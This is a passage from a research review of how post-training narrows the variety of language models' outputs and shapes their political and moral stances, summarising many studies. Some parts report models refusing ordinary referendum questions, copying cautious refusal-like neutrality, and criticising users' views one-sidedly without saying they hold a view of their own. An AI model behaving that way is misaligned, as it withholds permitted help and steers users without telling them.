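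Lake, Choi and Durrett, whose sorting of answers into "yes", "no" and "both" was discussed earlier, offer a different defence of tuned models. They attribute most of the apparent drop in diversity to post-training removing irrelevant and unhelpful text and moving the model towards longer answers, each of which covers information that the base model would spread over several. A measure that compares whole answers cannot detect the range of content within a single answer.

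That defence seems largely right for information, since someone who asks once is better off getting five positions than one at random. It works less well for argument. A survey may give common ownership two sentences, where a base model that happened to take that side would spend the whole text on it. The survey still includes the position but may leave out most of the case for it. These comparisons do not test how well a tuned model makes that case when someone asks for it.

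### Similarity between companies' models

If each company's model narrowed toward different answers, people could recover some variety by switching chatbots. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto or a product description, and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They report on 25 of the models in detail.

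Within a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated prompts had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Between different models, the average similarity for the same prompt ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different companies in different countries, had an average similarity of 0.81 and used several of the same phrases to describe a phone case. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced an identical motto.

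Jiang and colleagues did not compare base models with tuned ones, and they leave the cause open, mentioning pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination as candidates. If models are trained on one another's answers, as Olmo 3 was, some convergence between different companies' models would not be surprising.

They also collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to these prompts, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models and judge models matched the human ratings less well for answers that people considered about equally good or disagreed about. This matters for the theory set out earlier, because when a reward model gives equally good answers different scores, training amplifies the difference.

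Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarities have no proper baseline. Any two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and a rough length, so they will be far more alike than answers to unrelated prompts, whoever writes them. A fairer baseline is the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they found a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72 for such pairs, depending on how they identified the ideas, with 20% or 32% of the pairs above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-prompt pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

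Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, though a smaller effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the similarity score only modestly predicts whether two answers contain the same idea. This weakens every result in this field that relies on embeddings, including the fall on PRISM, but it matters less when comparing one model before and after training, because both versions answer the same prompts.

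The best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers seemed to form two groups on a two-dimensional plot, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read the answers and label each comparison. In 2,150 answers from the original models, 90% mentioned a river and 3% mentioned anything to do with weaving. In 750 answers from 15 more recent models, 81% mentioned a river, and the other comparisons, such as a glacier or a calligrapher, were varied but individually rare. Many of these rare comparisons came from five models that tended to give several metaphors per answer. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river.

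This is close to what default collapse would look like for opinions, where one answer dominates and alternatives exist but seldom appear. People may respond the same way. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from paid online participants, but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

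They then reworded the prompts, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Across 12 topics, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34% under the strongest rewordings. The number of different ideas did not clearly increase. Rewording seems to spread a model's answers somewhat more evenly across the ideas it already produces.

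Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, report the same tendency on knowledge questions. When a question had many valid answers, frontier models repeatedly gave a small set of standard ones.

### Claims compared with a web search

Counting claims avoids some of the problems with embeddings. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 different prompts for each topic. Another language model split the answers into about 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that imply each other. The researchers then calculated an effective number of claims by applying the same entropy formula as the Vendi score to the share of claims in each group. Larger samples contain more rare claims, so they cut the samples down until each covered about the same proportion of what its model would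 produce.

They found that diversity has risen over about three years of model releases, in every family they tested except Qwen. This does not fit well with the simple account that more post-training makes models steadily narrower. It also contrasts with Schaeffer and colleagues' result for metaphors, including those about time, where the average similarity within recent models was 0.81, about the same as in older ones. The two findings are compatible, since a model can learn and state more facts about a topic without its creative writing becoming more varied.

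Every system was still less diverse than the top 40 pages of a Google search, which Wright and colleagues consider a weak baseline. Letting a model consult search results narrowed the gap. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. On topics tied to a particular country, the models' knowledge reflected English sources more than sources in the local language, so a reader who relies on a chatbot for that country's history will tend to get the English-language version. That could matter for dissent where local accounts differ, though the study did not measure dissent.

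All of these models had been instruction-tuned, so we can't infer the effect of tuning from the gap with web search. Forty web pages also have many authors, and one model is perhaps better compared with one author. Finally, counting claims isn't the same as counting positions. "The revolution began in February" and "the tsar abdicated in March" count as two claims, although they don't conflict.

### Whether the sameness starts in the base model

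The most serious challenge to blaming post-training for less varied output is *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), in which Fortier, Chen and West argue that the base model already has strong preferences, which post-training reveals and amplifies. West and a coauthor had found in 2025 that base models were better than tuned models at randomness and creativity.

Fortier and colleagues measured how similar the answers were after each stage of post-training in four models from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families, using the same 100 requests as Jiang and colleagues. Answers were already very similar after SFT, and later stages made them only slightly more similar. The prompts with the most uniform answers after SFT nearly always had the most uniform answers at the end too. Unlike Karouzos and colleagues, they did not include a base model in this comparison. It therefore shows that convergence comes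 before preference training, but not how much of it SFT caused.

To find out, they ran SFT themselves on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors on unrelated topics, which taught the model the format "X is a Y" without suggesting what to compare time or doubt to. The trained model still tended to give the same comparison for four of the five topics tested. Its answers about hope were more varied.

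They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data and checked whether the model adopted it. When the added metaphor was already the model's most common answer, its share of answers after training was between 48% and 92%. When it was the sixth most common, it reached between 1% and 12%. When it was one the model had never used, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it, even though the test prompt was identical to the training prompt.

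In the last experiment, Fortier and colleagues asked three base models, without training them, to complete a sentence such as "time is". Llama's metaphors varied widely, from rubber bands to worms. When the researchers put a cheerful assistant's opening in front of the same sentence, 87% of Llama's answers compared time to a river. The base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 converged on a thief, in 85% and 76% of answers. Answers converged less on other topics. For hope, the most common comparison made up about a third of each model's answers. In related work, Lake and colleagues had found that examples and hints in the prompt could get a base model to give answers much like a tuned model's.

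These results make it hard to argue that post-training creates the sameness from nothing. They are weaker evidence that post-training does no harm, because the base model kept its variety under a plain prompt, while a finished assistant is in effect always under the prompt that removes it. The most common answer also differed in some cases between the base model, the small SFT experiment and Meta's own tuned version, so post-training appears to affect which answer is most common.

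Another possible explanation for the last experiment's result is the base models' own training data, which for some recent models, such as Olmo 3, includes instruction data. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have converged more readily because it was trained on more text of this kind. A base model trained on many assistants' answers could have learned that an assistant compares time to a river. The researchers did not examine the pretraining data, and they point out that their evidence comes from one task and five topics. Whether the same holds for political views is an open question, but it is plausible, since a view that is rare in the training text gives SFT little to amplify.

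### None of these studies isolates safety data

Measuring how safety tuning affects the range of views a model expresses would require training two copies that differ only in their safety data and comparing the positions they take. None of these studies does that. Think and Instruct both learned from safety examples. RL-Zero did not, but it also missed the rest of SFT and preference training. Jiang, Wright and their colleagues tested finished models, and Fortier and colleagues varied only metaphors. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) writes that the question of how to make models safe without making them uniform is understudied, which is a fair description of the research on output diversity.

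There is some indirect evidence, most of which suggests that safety data is not the main cause of the general narrowing. Diversity fell by more than half in the finished Olmo 3 models on tasks such as summarising news and solving school algebra problems, where a model has almost nothing to refuse.

Instruct lost more diversity than Think during preference tuning on PRISM, 11 points against 3, and far more on news summaries, 53 points against 8 on one dataset. Safety examples made up a larger share of Instruct's preference data, so the PRISM result alone seems to suggest that safety tuning reduced diversity. But Karouzos and colleagues' explanation, that Think had little variety left to lose, accounts for both results without any role for safety.

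But these averages could easily hide an effect on radical positions. If safety training made a model refuse 10 of 500 prompts in identical words, the answers to those 10 would have no diversity, but the average over 500 would fall by only about 2%. The requests that Jiang and colleagues used are even less likely to reveal such an effect, because they came from a collection with toxic prompts removed.

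SFT may still be able to teach a model a new refusal, despite the failure of the sandwich metaphor. When Fortier and colleagues repeated an implausible metaphor five to seven times in a training set of about a thousand examples, the model learned it. Olmo 3 Think's SFT data contains roughly 90,000 safety examples.

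## Questionnaires and default answers: which political and moral views models give

The studies of variety do not show which positions models take. To find out, researchers give models opinion polls or read models' essays and advice on political and moral questions.

This work has produced three findings that are easy to confuse. Some studies find that models lean to one side, usually the left. Others find that models' answers fall near the middle of the local parties' positions. A few find that the answers favour existing arrangements. For example, a model that leans left might recommend a land tax where a conservative would leave owners untaxed. A model that favours existing arrangements would defend private ownership in France, but state ownership in a country where the state already owned all the land.

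A model's left or right lean is weak evidence of how it treats radical views, because it can side with a centre-left party on every question without mentioning common ownership. A pull to the centre works against radical views, since few of them fall between the positions of the main parties. A preference for existing arrangements is the most directly relevant, because radicals by definition want to replace basic institutions.

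### American opinion polls

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a test made up of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans. They gave each question to a model with no other context and recorded the probability it assigned to each lettered answer. They compared these probabilities with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, Mormons and people aged 65 or over.

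The comparison takes into account that most answers lie on a scale. The Wasserstein distance W between two distributions is the least work it takes to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it travels along the scale. For a question with N answers, the agreement score is

$$1-\frac{W}{N-1}$$

averaged over all questions, so 1 means a perfect match. Suppose people split 40, 30, 20 and 10% between four answers that run from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model that always answers "a great deal" is at distance 1 and scores 0.67. A model that guesses, giving each answer 25%, is at distance 0.5 and scores 0.83.

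Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The base models' answers were closest to those of people who were politically moderate, had lower incomes, and were Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's tuned models gave answers closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. AI21's one tuned model still answered much like the base models, so tuning doesn't always produce this shift.

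Agreement with every ideological group fell between OpenAI's base model davinci and the tuned text-davinci-003. It fell least for liberals, from 0.77 to 0.72, compared with a fall from 0.77 to 0.66 for very conservative people. People usually describe this change as a move to the left, which is slightly inaccurate because the tuned model also moved further from liberals.

Part of the reason is that text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one answer to most questions. It chose answers approving of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which Santurkar and colleagues describe as close to a caricature of liberal opinion. When they exaggerated each group's most common views, text-davinci-003 matched the exaggerated views of liberals and moderates. The theory of preference training predicts this. It also means that the model's answers lost the disagreements among liberals, as well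 as conservative views.

The example of the guessing model shows a weakness in the base models' side of this comparison. A base model that doesn't follow the question and spreads its probability evenly can get a good score. It will also best match whichever group is most evenly divided, which could explain some of the base models' apparent closeness to moderates and poorer people. OpenAI's smallest base model, ada, had the highest score of all nine models for every ideological and income group. When Santurkar and colleagues told the models to answer as members of particular groups, the others generally moved somewhat closer to the group, but ada didn't. Some of what tuning removed was therefore probably guesswork.

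### Other countries, and the stage at which stances form

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, ran a similar comparison with international surveys. They used 245 questions to compare the answers of people in seven countries with those of nine open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at different stages of training. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers agreed more with Nigerians' than with Americans', by 2.5 percentage points. After tuning, they agreed more with Americans', by 3.5 points. The gap between its agreement with Americans and with Jordanians grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points in the Americans' favor, and the same gap for Chinese respondents grew from 1.4 to 3.1. The other models moved in the same direction, while agreement with Germans and Australians changed little relative to agreement with Americans.

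These shifts are small, and because the measure is relative, it doesn't show whether the models moved towards Americans or away from everyone else. The shifts do suggest that the baseline for what counts as a mainstream or dissenting answer becomes more American with tuning.

Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model that helped train one of these models, Starling. When it scored statements about topics such as which country has the best flag, its ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.85 with the one Americans gave in a 2023 Gallup poll. But the language model trained with it kept a ranking close to its base model's. Ryan and colleagues conclude that preference training has little influence on topics that its prompts don't cover. If that is right, raters may have little effect on a model's default view of hereditary monarchy, because they probably almost never see the subject.

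Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' stances during training. They started from four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and saved versions along the way. Each version wrote five answers to each of 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, across 11 topics. GPT-4o rated how supportive, neutral or opposed each answer was, so the models never had to pick from a list.

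SFT changed stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, raised the neutral share of answers about immigration by 38 points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written examples of everyday tasks, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points. These shifts match the data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, not political views.

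Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5's tendency to give cautious answers that resemble refusals. If they are right, this is an example of the copied caution mentioned earlier, and it can affect models that were never trained on safety data.

Preference training on two standard datasets changed stances less. One, HH-RLHF, is partly safety data because it records which answers people found more helpful or more harmless. Stances on abortion stayed about the same after training on it. With the other dataset, UltraFeedback, a variant of DPO called SimPO raised support on the topic of climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from both datasets as minimal, which slightly understates them.

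Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets, which mostly differ in style and rarely take different sides. They tested this by building 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a view and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, changed almost nothing, probably because it penalizes moving away from the SFT model. This qualifies the theory set out earlier, which assumed that raters compare answers with different views. They seldom do in ordinary preference data, so a model's default stance may come mainly from the example answers in SFT.

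### What a forced choice measures

Most questionnaires make a model pick a side, but someone who asks the same questions in a chat may well get an overview of both sides. OpinionQA includes a refusal option for some questions but excludes it from the agreement score, and some tuned models chose it only 1–2% of the time.

*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in six recent models, using 50 contested policy questions such as whether a universal basic income should replace means-tested welfare. When made to choose, Muse Glimmer 30B took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on only 4%. When a user instead mentioned leaning one way and asked for help thinking the question through, both models reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies, so a user would hardly notice the large difference that a questionnaire would show between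 them.

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the questions from Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing parties. Their positions on the left-right scale also varied less than the positions of politicians within most parties.

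Barmettler then gave nine leading models the government's summaries of 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and had them vote yes or no. The main results exclude Gemini 3.1 Pro because it refused 98% of the time when given only the short summary in German. It refused 13% of the time when given the full booklet, which includes arguments from both sides.

On the referendums, the lean to the left disappeared. Agreement fell by 37 percentage points with the Social Democrats but by only 6 with the centre-right FDP. Five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. Barmettler warns that some of the fall comes from replacing a four-point scale with a yes-or-no answer. Still, a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

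Grok voted no on 94% of the proposals and Mistral on 83%, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change. That may be right for Grok and Mistral, but the other six models voted yes about half the time, so their move to the centre needs another explanation.

The models may be repeating results they remember, since their training data probably included press coverage of many of these votes. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result 98% of the time. A model that repeats past results will agree most with the parties that usually win, which in Switzerland tend to be in the centre, so Barmettler seems wrong to argue that remembering results wouldn't determine which party a model agrees with. Barmettler found no significant drop in matches with the result for votes held after a model's release. But the two models with published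 figures had only eight such votes each, so this check could easily miss a real drop.

Mistral's votes also depended on the language. It voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers, though it refused many of the Romansh questions. Votes that vary this much with the language are hard to describe as a political position.

Barmettler and Pradhan et al. tested only finished chatbots, not base models, so their results can't show what tuning changed. For that comparison, Barmettler relies on earlier research, which found base models near the political centre and tuned models further left.

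### Political texts in Swedish

People more often ask a chatbot to write something than to fill in a questionnaire. Before the Swedish election of September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues had six models write about 107 policy proposals, such as adopting the euro (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, including speeches, letters and social media posts. Each prompt had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea, and one that called it a bad idea. This made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 responses in total. Another model judged which side each text took and classed fewer than 1% of the responses as refusals.

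With the neutral prompts, most of GPT's texts were balanced or descriptive on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok wrote mainly one-sided texts in favour of 50 proposals, and DeepSeek did so for 38. No model wrote mainly opposing texts on any proposal. Even GPT's balanced texts don't quite amount to Overton pluralism, because a text can weigh the case for and against cutting a tax without mentioning anyone who would abolish it.

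The models seem to have supported so many proposals because they often just went along with the one in the prompt. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already assumes a side. On average, the five models other than Grok also supported both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the existing law on gender recognition, although these proposals point in opposite political directions.

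*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Chalmers University of Technology's press release about this study, presents the result as a pull to the centre. The evidence is the distance between the models and the eight parties in parliament. Each party has a position between −2 (complete disagreement) and 2 (complete agreement) on each proposal, and each model has an average on the same scale. No party has a 0 on any proposal, because the voter guides that supplied the positions offered no neutral option. A model that wrote only balanced texts would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the party with the mildest positions.

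The measured distances, from 1.45 to 1.92, all fall in that range. The Social Democrats were the closest party for all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The models may well be centrist, but balanced texts, or texts whose stances cancel out, could produce similar numbers.

Grok differed most from the other models on migration, crime and gender. It supported requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, with an average score of 1.2, while the others averaged about 0. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects such results to Elon Musk's stated wish for Grok to be closer to his own political views, according to Chalmers University of Technology. If she is right, a company partly chooses the direction of its chatbot's default answers, and there is no reason to expect tuning to push every model the same way.

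The models usually followed the other two versions of the prompt. Averaged over the proposals, they argued in favour 83–93% of the time when told that a proposal was a good idea, and against it 97–99% of the time when told it was a bad one. Many of the proposals call for some change, so the lower rate of arguing in favour could reflect a preference for existing arrangements, but Bruinsma and colleagues did not test that, and they had no base models for comparison.

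Models' predictions of other people's opinions also show signs of a pull to the centre. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) reports that models overstated the concern of Americans who worry less about climate change and understated the concern of those who worry more. Anyone who used such a model in place of a poll would underestimate how much people disagree.

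### The preference for existing arrangements

To detect a preference for the status quo, researchers have to keep the trade-off the same and change only which policy is already in place. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović did this. In one of their prompts, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. In the matching prompt, the pause is already the policy, the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

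ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports a test of six chatbots on 24 scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. The researchers varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented every case both as a new plan and as an existing one. Across 28,800 responses, the chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Differences between chatbots explained only about 6% of the variation. The chatbots showed no clear bias of this kind in advice about recipes and home heating, so the preference may be stronger for public policy than for private decisions.

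This is probably the most relevant of these results to radical views, because the preference doesn't depend on what the policy is. It would favor an existing radical arrangement as much as a conventional one. But a pause for wind turbines is a much smaller change than replacing a parliament with a monarch, and the experiment doesn't show whether the preference grows with the size of the change. Caution about change is also common in people and often sensible. Like the other studies from 2026, this one tested chatbots without comparing them with their base models, so the preference could come from the training text.

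In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes suggests that users ask the chatbot to make the case for doing something new. This remedy assumes that chatbots can argue for change when asked, even if they don't by default, and it only helps users who suspect a problem.

A general tendency to say no may explain part of the result. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports an experiment in which models favoured doing nothing in moral dilemmas more than people did, even when acting might have helped more people. The models were also biased towards answering "no", including when the researchers reworded a question so that "yes" was the logically equivalent answer. In the wind turbine example, the chatbot in effect says no twice, first to introducing the pause and then to repealing it. This bias could also explain some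 of Grok's and Mistral's votes on the Swiss referendums, where voting no meant voting against change.

### Advice on moral questions

Pradhan and colleagues also tested how much a model's own position affects its advice. Their full set has 220 questions with two opposing answers each, on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI systems. They treat the side a model picks in the forced choice as its own. The model then advises two users, one leaning towards each side, and judges score both replies from −4 to 4, with positive scores for replies that favour the model's side.

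The average of the two scores measures the influence of the model's position, and half the difference measures the influence of the user's. If a model's replies score 3 for the user who shares its view and 1 for the user who doesn't, the influence of its position is 2 and that of the user's is 1. A model that agreed with both users as strongly as possible would score 4 and −4, giving 0 for the influence of its own position and 4 for the user's.

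On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral and Qwen mostly went along with the user, while Sonnet and Muse usually declined to reach a verdict. Grok argued for its own view, with an own influence of 1.5 compared with 0.3 or less for the others. A user with a radical policy view would therefore probably get encouragement from some of these models and a balanced discussion from others. All six could argue either side at nearly full strength when asked, so the differences are in their default behavior.

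Every model pushed its own view more than four times harder on moral questions than on policy questions. Across all five subjects, replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position 46% of the time when the user disagreed with the model, and 16% of the time when the user agreed with it. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not say that it held a view of its own. In the paper's moral example, Sonnet takes the conventional side, pushing back directly when a user leans towards letting an executive exploit a competitor's confidential information, though models may not always take the conventional side.

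Companies publish tests of political bias, but Pradhan and colleagues found no comparable evaluation of advice on contested moral questions. This may partly explain why models are more restrained on policy, though the study can't establish the cause. A dissenter who doubts that having children is permissible might meet more one-sided criticism than one who wants to abolish a tax.

That remains a guess, because the moral questions are dilemmas about how to act in a particular situation. They don't cover general theories like those in the PhilPapers survey, which asks professional philosophers for their views on free will, ethics and other subjects. Forcing a choice between two answers is also a poor way to look for minority positions. A model asked whether to report fraud despite a confidentiality agreement can choose to report it or not, but can't reject the question's assumptions.

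## Training experiments and studies of internals: is the opposing view lost or withheld?

Neither tests of default answers nor the theory of preference training can settle whether a model could still argue well for a view it never volunteers. Some researchers have therefore trained models towards one side of a disagreement and checked whether they could still take the other. Others have examined the internal computations of tuned models for signs of views they no longer express.

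### Training towards one side

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible answers. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, each with two opposite poles. On the hierarchy dimension, for example, someone who disagrees with a team leader can defend their own view or defer to the leader's experience. Other dimensions contrast personal goals with loyalty to a group, or detailed plans with flexible ones.

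For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model to prefer one pole and another to prefer the opposite. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama. They raised the training pressure by training longer or weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They held back 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

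Each saved version of the model received three kinds of prompt. The default prompt named no view. The steering prompt described one pole as a principle and told the model to answer accordingly. The recognition prompt described the same principle but asked only which of the two answers fitted it. A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the model got it right for both poles, so a model that always picks the same answer scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

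The table gives average results on held-out questions after SFT. The results on everyday questions are for Llama 3.1, and those on political questions come from a smaller version of the experiment, described below.

| | Default answer is on the trained side | Follows both sides when told to | Recognises both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday values, at the start | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
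| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |
| Political survey, at the start | 50% | 46% | 13% |
| After one-sided training | 93% | 31% | 33% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 66% | 64% |

The starting defaults are necessarily 50% because the averages combine runs in opposite directions. On the everyday questions, steerability had fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. The final results were almost the same for work and family, which the models had never trained on, so the training evidently changed how they handled the underlying value and not just particular questions.

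With DPO, the default became almost completely one-sided at every setting, but the loss of steerability depended on the penalty. At β = 0.5, a strong penalty, the model still followed both poles on more than 80% of questions, compared with fewer than 25% at β = 20. A model can therefore have a one-sided default and remain steerable, although β = 20 is within the range that developers typically use.

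The RLHF runs also varied how much the simulated raters disagreed. With the weakest penalty, the model's default was on the trained side for 92% of questions when the raters were unanimous, 93% when a quarter of them dissented, and still 70% when they split 55:45. When a quarter dissented, the reward model had learned to favor the majority's side on most questions, so the dissenters had almost no effect on the final model. This is the kind of amplification the theory predicts.

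### "Can't" or "won't"?

On most of the questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" failures. "Won't" failures, where steering failed but recognition did not, were much less common.

They then briefly trained the final Llama models on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both poles. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it. One of the twelve models was a clear exception; its default fell to 35% on the trained side.

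The one-sided training probably left most of the models' knowledge of the six dimensions of human values in place and changed how they used it. A few updates on questions of the form "which answer fits this principle?" are unlikely to have taught the models that knowledge from scratch. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks.

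The same similarity could explain some of the original loss. In training, the models were given two options and learned to pick the one from the trained side, and the recognition prompt also gives two options. A model that has learned to pick the individualist option whenever one appears will fail the recognition test, even if it can still describe collectivism well. The final recognition score of 11% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the models were systematically picking the individualist option.

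Written answers held up better, as this explanation would predict. Dierking and colleagues removed the two options, asked for a few sentences, and had another model rate the position taken from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the requested side. When told to argue against its training, Llama averaged 6.28 before training, 5.94 after 48 updates and 4.89 after 1,314. By then it could follow both instructions on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions, but its prose still leaned towards the requested side. GPT-4.1 mini's prose also followed the instruction for most of training and got worse only in the last two saved versions.

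The prose results matter more than the multiple-choice ones for someone who wants an essay, and they show a smaller but real loss. A score of 5 means the answer only leans towards the requested view, which is close to the half-hearted essay in the student example. After recognition training the average rose to 6.63, higher than at the start, but this counts only valid answers, and one of the twelve models produced few of those.

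In the RLHF runs, the loss of steerability in written answers did not grow as the penalty weakened. The models with the weakest penalty ended up more steerable (5.38) than those trained at β = 10 (4.31), though all lost steerability as training went on. Some of the strictly penalised models had also become poor at giving either of the offered answers, so their low scores may reflect general damage to the models.

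### The same test on political questions

To test political views rather than everyday values, Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment with survey questions from the Pew Research Center. They kept 719 political questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers, and trained one model towards each group's answers. Before this training, the model gave the liberal group's answer 82% of the time.

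Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, a much smaller loss than on the everyday questions, partly because it started so low. Recognition rose from 13% to 33%, which doesn't fit well with the idea that models stop following a view because they stop recognising it. At the start, the model followed both groups on at least a third of the questions without passing the recognition test for those questions, so it didn't need to pass that test to take a side.

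Recognition training again helped, and left the models more steerable than they were at the start, so the original 46% was not the limit of what the model could do. Some of the poor steerability of ordinary chatbots on politics may be just as easy to repair, but this is one experiment with two training runs on political questions.

### How far these results carry

Dierking and colleagues made the training signal one-sided so that they could attribute any loss to it. Real post-training has many aims. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference data rarely sets opposing views against each other. Instruction data may well include requests to write from a particular viewpoint, which would help preserve steerability. GPT-4.1 mini was also already a finished chatbot when the experiment began. The experiments therefore show what strong one-sided pressure can do, but they are weaker evidence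 of how much of it happens in practice.

Dierking and colleagues cite *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen and others, 2026), which found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks. This comparison is more realistic because it uses ordinary models, but it does not isolate the cause.

The models were also fairly small, and each setting had only one training run per pole. Most importantly, Dierking and colleagues chose questions on which either answer would be reasonable. Deferring to a team leader, for example, is much less radical than advocating hereditary monarchy. Radical views are rarer in the base model's training text, so they might be easier to lose and harder to recover, but the study did not test this.

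### Setting the mix of views directly

Recognition training restores steerability but leaves the default one-sided. To change the default, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer chooses how often each view should appear and training penalises departures from that mix. In the ideal case, the share of answers that express view s is

$$p^*(s)\propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}$$

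Here p_RLHF(s) is the share that ordinary preference training would produce, q(s) is the developer's target, and a smaller η gives the target more weight. The method changes only how often each view appears. It keeps the relative probabilities of answers that express the same view as ordinary training would leave them, so the model should still be more likely to produce the better essays for common ownership than the worse ones.

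In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred private ownership of land, and training at β = 10 left common ownership in only 1.7% of answers. With η = 1 and an equal target for both views, common ownership would appear in about 41%. A target can also help preserve a rare view. If common ownership appeared in 2% of the base model's answers, ordinary training would reduce it to about one answer in 2,800, while a target of 2% would keep it in about one in 72.

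One language model decides which prompts are relevant to the chosen value dimension, and another scores each sampled answer on a seven-point scale. Training then compares the scores with the target. Dierking and colleagues tested this in two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first run rewarded answers that favoured competition and status, and set a target mix of views on hierarchy. The share of rewarded answers rose from 43% to 97%, and the mismatch between the model's views on hierarchy and the target, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.58 to 0.24. The second run rewarded answers that favoured enjoyment over restraint, and set a target for individual versus group loyalties. That mismatch fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions involved both values and the two aims conflicted.

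These results are preliminary, and the practical method is looser than the formula. It pools answers across all relevant prompts, so a model could meet an equal target by always defending private ownership when asked about farmland and always defending common ownership when asked about cities. Someone who asked repeatedly about farmland would still see only one view. Dierking and colleagues also did not test whether the method preserves steerability. If a developer sets the target for a radical view at zero, the model will hardly ever raise it.

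### Training that shifts views on other subjects

In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, the training and test questions concerned the same value. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat found that training a model on one subject can also change its views on apparently unrelated subjects (*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026).

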